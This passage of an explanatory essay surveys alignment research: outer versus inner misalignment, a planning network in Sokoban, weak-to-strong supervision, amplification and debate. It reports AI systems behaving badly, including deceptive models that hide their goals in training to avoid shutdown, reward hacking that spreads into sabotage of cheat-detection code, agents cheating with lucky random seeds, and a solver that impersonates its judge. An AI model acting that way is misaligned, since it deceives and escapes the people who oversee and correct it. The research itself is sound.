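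Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead classifies a failure by whether it came mainly from incorrect rewards during training or from the model's *inductive biases*, the tendencies that determine how it generalizes. This avoids inventing scores for situations that never occurred in training, and those scores couldn't have influenced the model anyway. But a failure can have several causes, and it can be hard to tell which one was the main one.

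*"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* goes further, claiming that if training successfully optimizes what it measures, any failure to generalize to deployment is an outer one. CoinRun would then be an outer failure, because the agent did very well on its training levels. The post gives birth control as an example of an outer failure of evolution. The disagreement is largely about whether the choice of training situations is part of the objective. In CoinRun this makes little practical difference, since both sides could recommend moving the coin during training.

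Deception is a more serious problem, because the test works only on bad behavior that someone has already seen. Shah and colleagues compare a model that does what its designers intended with one that has an undesired goal and knows that people may shut it down if it misbehaves. The two models behave identically in training and earn the same high reward. Once the deceptive model acts on its real goal, the test may classify the failure correctly, but the harm may already be done. Hubinger counts deception as an inner alignment problem if it requires mesa-optimization, and otherwise as a problem of objective robustness.

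### How sharp is the line between goals and abilities?

Shah has a separate objection to the lower two rows of the table. He expects performance to improve smoothly as models get more data, computing power and capacity, with no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. An agent that misses the coin could just as well lack the ability to pursue coins as have the wrong objective.

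The formal definition makes this worse. If the behavioral objective is whatever best explains all of a model's behavior, then a robot that keeps driving into a wall has the objective of driving into that wall and pursues it perfectly, so every failure of capability becomes a failure of objective. Koch and his co-authors avoid this by borrowing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. The goal of reaching the end of the level predicts the CoinRun agent's path well, whereas a goal of staying near the top of the map adds nothing to the observation that the upside-down agent is stuck.

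For the ICML version, Koch and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. They used fixed rules to generate paths through a 20-by-20 grid with random start and goal positions. One set of paths imitated the maze agent, taking the shortest route to a fixed square after the real goal had moved elsewhere. Another imitated an incompetent policy that wandered at random unless it crossed the one route it knew. The researchers then compared two explanations of each path. The path could come from an agent heading for some goal, with some rate of random error, or from a "device" that chose each move by a fixed rule based on the kind of square in front of it. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that the wrong-goal policy was goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for the incompetent one.

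This partly answers Shah by showing that a calculation, as well as intuition, can tell the two failures apart, at least when they are extreme. But the researchers designed these paths to be clear examples, and the result depends on which goals and rules they allowed. The measure is a probability, so it also fits Shah's view that real failures lie along a range.

### Do mesa-optimizers exist?

In his map, Koch wrote that nobody had yet produced a mesa-optimizer in modern machine learning. The usual example was humans, as products of evolution. The reply to *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* quoted above also says that neither its writer nor Shah expected mesa-optimizers to appear in practice. Another participant was surprised, having read an older comment in which Shah seemed to expect them.

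The best evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained a network to play by rewarding success, without building in any method of planning. It solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it had learned to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied the causal role of plans in this kind of network. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found a representation of the plan that influences the network's moves, and suggested that the network searches in two directions at once.

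In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. Certain parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, hold a map of the board showing which way each box will move from each square. The network extends possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last steps, so another path can take over. If two good paths remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

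The researchers checked this by interfering with the network. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. By changing the channels for box and agent movement, they could make the agent take a different move of their choosing 88% of the time. Strengthening the connections that extend paths enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 board. Four other networks trained separately had similar mechanisms.

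Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers with agent-like behavior exist. They also report a small mismatch with the base objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the path channels do not depend on a plan's length. The network usually takes short routes only because they connect to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

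There is strong evidence that the Sokoban network searches, but weaker evidence that it has an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues say only that its path channels are similar in some ways to a function that scores possible moves. The network still seems to meet Hubinger's definition, which depends on the search. Koch's remark is therefore out of date for small networks that play games. Taufeeque and colleagues leave open whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal. The mismatch they found is also harmless, so their work shows that a mesa-objective can differ from the training reward, but not that the difference is dangerous.

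### When a bad reward teaches more than cheating

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a failure that is partly outer and partly inner. The researchers taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating and cooperating with malicious users.

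Under the scoring test, the cheating is an outer alignment failure because it earned a high reward. The sabotage is harder to classify, because the training reward measured success on programming tasks and has no obvious value for how a model deals with a malicious user. Ngo's question about causes has a mixed answer. The flawed reward led the model to cheat on tests, but something about how the model generalizes turned that habit into sabotage.

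One of the paper's remedies separates these two causes. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The reward was as flawed as before, and only what the model learned from it had changed. On Koch's tree, the cheating therefore belongs under outer alignment, and its spread to other behavior fits better under objective robustness. A developer could prevent both by fixing the reward, but one who can't find every flaw can still use this remedy to limit the spread.

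## Comparing ways to supervise an AI system

To train an AI system on a better signal, people have to write examples, grade answers or build systems that check its work. The resulting model may also arrive later or perform worse than a rival's model trained without these steps. The extra effort, delay and lost performance are part of the alignment tax.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

A developer who accepts the alignment tax alone may fall behind one who doesn't. The EA Forum entry therefore mentions helping groups coordinate as well as persuading individual developers.

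Research can reduce the alignment tax in two ways. It can make easily aligned algorithms competitive, perhaps ones whose beliefs and decisions people can readily interpret, or it can align the algorithms developers already use. The second approach looks more promising, since a new kind of algorithm would have to catch up with methods that already get most of the field's money and attention. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) took this approach in *AI safety via debate*. They wanted safe systems to compete with unsafe ones, so their method doesn't restrict how a network works inside.

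Koch doubted that deduction, an existing kind of algorithm, could be misaligned, and Shah compared badly chosen axioms to a badly chosen reward. Koch had reason to suspect that Christiano meant induction, since Christiano had argued that Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, could be "malign". The DeepMind agent that redefined a theorem's symbols shows that deduction can fail much as Shah described, because the fault lay in the definitions. But the agent chose those definitions itself, so the misalignment was in the agent rather than in the rules of inference.

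Choosing how to supervise a learning algorithm is mainly an outer alignment problem, though even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right goal.

### Tasks a person can demonstrate or judge

Christiano divides outer alignment into learning from a teacher, roughly the easy part, and going beyond any teacher, roughly the hard part. Which applies depends on whether a person can demonstrate the task and, if not, whether a person can judge an attempt at it. Irving and colleagues' example of a task people can demonstrate is picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Hardly anyone could steer an unfamiliar robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. When an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, neither demonstrating nor judging is enough.

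Koch lists three methods for training an AI on a task that a person can teach. Suppose someone wants a robot to clean a room. With *imitation*, the robot copies what the person does, including any habit of sweeping dust under the rug. With *learning from feedback*, it tries different things and the person scores them. With *inferring preferences*, it works out from the person's behavior that they want a clean floor, then looks for the best way to get one. Christiano notes that feedback and inference tend to need less data from the teacher, which matters when the teacher's time is expensive.

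Koch wasn't sure that imitation and inference were separate. As far as he knew, most "imitation learning" inferred the teacher's goal and used it as a reward, and true copying was rare. This is wrong for today's language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human writing, mistakes included, and then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Both stages are plain imitation, with no separate step that infers what the writers wanted.

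Reinforcement learning usually comes after supervised fine-tuning. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) started with a Gemini model that had already been fine-tuned this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In areas such as creative writing, developers rely heavily on ratings from human experts or other language models, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The paper adds that human ratings are expensive and that the model being trained can exploit weaknesses in machine ratings. In math and programming, a program can often check the answer, so no person or model has to rate it.

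A teacher also limits what a system can learn. Shah points out that a system can't learn to outperform a person from demonstrations alone, and that feedback won't teach it good behavior the person wouldn't recognize as good. He contrasts this with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move no human would have played. AlphaGo could find that move because its reward depended on winning, not on people's opinions.

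Some tasks are harder to judge than they look. Shah imagines asking a system with access to a library to write an original novel. The system combines passages from five books into something that reads well. To catch the copying, a judge would have to search thousands of books or see how the system produced the text.

### Extrapolating from a teacher

For tasks that no teacher understands, Koch considered three options. The system could extrapolate from what it had learned, researchers could try to infer people's real preferences and use them as the objective, or they could build a better teacher. He had the least hope for extrapolation because machine learning algorithms were notoriously bad at handling situations unlike their training.

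Researchers now study a version of this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the 2023 experiment that began this work, in which Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model only on the labels of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. This was surprising because the training pushed the stronger model to reproduce the weaker one's labels, including the wrong ones.

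Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. One task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60%, the student 75% and a student with correct labels 80%, the result would be 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The test data included examples from different sources than the training data.

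Koch's view now looks too pessimistic, but extrapolation would work less well in practice than the 0.97 score implies. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on correct labels that the researchers had hidden from them. Nobody supervising a system that surpasses all human experts would have such labels. Wen and colleagues also report that the agents cheated, including by picking lucky random seeds.

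They then tried two of the agents' methods on math and programming tasks. The best one worked on both. The other failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were much worse there. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. These methods seem to work largely by bringing out what the strong model already knows, so they may not help with tasks it knows little about.

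Other tests vary the task. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method improved performance on hard problems even when the model had practiced only on easy ones. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was almost zero or negative. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, however, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked problems by how thousands of language models had done on them, and found that training on only easy or only hard problems did not give consistent gains across the whole range. So a student can surpass its teacher, but nobody can yet predict when it will, so extrapolation is a poor thing to rely on for safety.

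### Inferring what people really want

If researchers knew what people truly valued, they could train a system to pursue it without depending on anyone's ability to judge the results. But an observer sees only people's behavior, which reflects both what they want and the mistakes they make.

Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. Both explanations predict the same moves, so watching more games won't show which is right. More generally, if *R* is what a person wants and *p* is the way they turn wants into actions, their behavior is *p*(*R*). Their behavior stays the same if we replace *R* with its opposite, −*R*, and *p* with a way of acting that does for any goal what *p* would do for the opposite goal.

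An observer therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes. A common assumption is that people act roughly optimally to get what they want. A system that assumed this about a smoker who keeps failing to quit would conclude that the smoker wants to smoke. Researchers could write a more detailed model of human error, but Koch thinks this would be as easy to get wrong as writing down people's values directly. Shah mentions a theorem that rules out a solution in the fully general case. He adds that we only need a solution for real people, which he calls "very, very difficult" rather than impossible.

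A system that only needs to match its teacher can often avoid this problem by copying the teacher's mistakes too, but one that is supposed to do better can't, because it has to know which parts of the teacher's behavior to leave out.

### Amplification

Shah explains the idea behind building a better teacher with a thought experiment. If a person could think about a decision for 1,000 years, and a system could learn to reach the same conclusion in minutes, the system would presumably be superintelligent. *Amplification*, the approach Christiano has worked on most, replaces the 1,000 years with a group of people who divide a question between them. It assumes that a person who can't answer a hard question can still split it into sub-questions whose answers would be enough. It then works in rounds:

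1. People answer simple questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers.
2. A person splits a harder question into sub-questions and gives them to copies of the model.
3. The person combines the model's answers into an answer to the harder question.
4. The model trains on many such questions and answers, until it can answer questions of this kind directly.
5. People repeat the process from the second step with the improved model and still harder questions.

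Suppose that every question splits into 5 sub-questions and that there are 4 levels below the first. The full tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 questions. At 10 minutes each, people would need about 130 hours to answer the top question, so a model learns to imitate the tree's output. In each round, a person handles only one question and its 5 sub-questions, because the model's answers replace the work on all the lower levels. After four rounds, if the imitation is good enough, the model can do the work of all 781 questions in one step.

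Christiano calls the unlimited version of this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In another form of amplification, the model learns to give answers the tree would approve of instead of copying the tree's answers.

Koch notes two open questions: whether the model stays intent-aligned through repeated rounds of imitation, and whether even an unlimited tree could answer every question. Some skills, such as an expert's feel for a chess position, may not divide into parts. Errors could also build up. If each answer in the example independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 781 were right would be about 1 in 2,500. The process therefore depends on people noticing bad sub-answers when they combine them.

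### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In practice, one model can play both sides.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or consider every argument, because each debater has chosen their strongest point.

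In another of their examples, a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After about 20 rounds of this, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In complexity theory terms, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE through debate, whereas checking answers directly covers only the class NP, which most researchers believe is smaller.

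That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors. Koch gives two conditions for debate to work in practice. Judging a debate must be easier than taking part in one, or people could not evaluate arguments they would never have thought of. Lying must also be harder than refuting a lie, or the debaters would learn to deceive the judge.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification by dividing each into an answerer, a questioner and a checker.

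| Role | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | A model that learns to imitate answers built from sub-answers | A debater that learns to win |
| Questioner | A person, or a model that imitates the person's sub-questions | The opposing debater, which learns to expose the answerer's mistakes |
| Checker | A person, or a model that imitates one, who combines the sub-answers | A judge, or a model that predicts the judge's decisions |

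Amplification and debate differ mainly in the questioner. Amplification relies on questions a person could think of, so it may miss a lie that only a very clever question would reveal. Debate trains the questioner to find such questions. It also makes it easier to choose among many options. To find the best of 64 vacation spots by comparing pairs, amplification needs a tree six levels deep, but in a debate the opponent only has to name one place better than the answerer's. Amplification would gain the same advantage if researchers trained its questioner to expose the answerer's errors and lies, so the two methods are more similar than they first appear.

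### Can weaker judges follow a debate?

Recent experiments give mixed support to Koch's first condition. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while listening to a single adviser did not improve it. However, the judges had only two options, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. When AI models were the judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but may have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

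Elasky and colleagues studied when debate succeeds and when it fails. They paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems, where they could check the answers. A critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a test developers could run before relying on debate.

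If the judge is too weak for debate, having the models collaborate may work better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checked the answer they agreed on. The weakest judges did 6.3% better this way than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did slightly worse. Models that share a false belief, or that have learned to cooperate against the judge, could agree on a wrong answer.

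### Arguments that hide their flaws

The main objection to debate concerns the second condition. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard steps, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the argument is wrong somewhere but be unable to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. The problem had already appeared in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

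Their solution changes who has to find the flaw. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* only has to state how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover has hidden an error so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give low probabilities to all the smaller claims. The prover then can't reliably point to any one of those probabilities as unreasonable, so it loses.

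Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The drawback is that some correct arguments lose as well. Suppose a proof has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. If the estimator gives each step a 97% chance, the whole proof has only about a 5% chance. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. In software, for example, a programmer could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one would matter little.

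The definition of stability in an early version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error. The result answers the objection for problems that have stable arguments, but nobody knows how many important questions do. The theorem also covers only ideal play, so it doesn't show that training would produce debaters that play this way.

### Training with debate

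Most debate experiments use models without training them to debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both sides on difficult math problems. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

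In a comparison run without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text posing as the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between those two.

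The critic also looked for minor faults in correct solutions, even when instructed to confirm them, because its reward depended on winning. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, since the judge favored length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, but they think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Lying was therefore harder than refuting a lie only under carefully chosen rules and on problems with a definite right answer.

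The experiment also gives some idea of the alignment tax. The researchers quartered the learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each training batch trained the model to solve problems. As a result, the model took longer to reach its best accuracy than it did without a critic.
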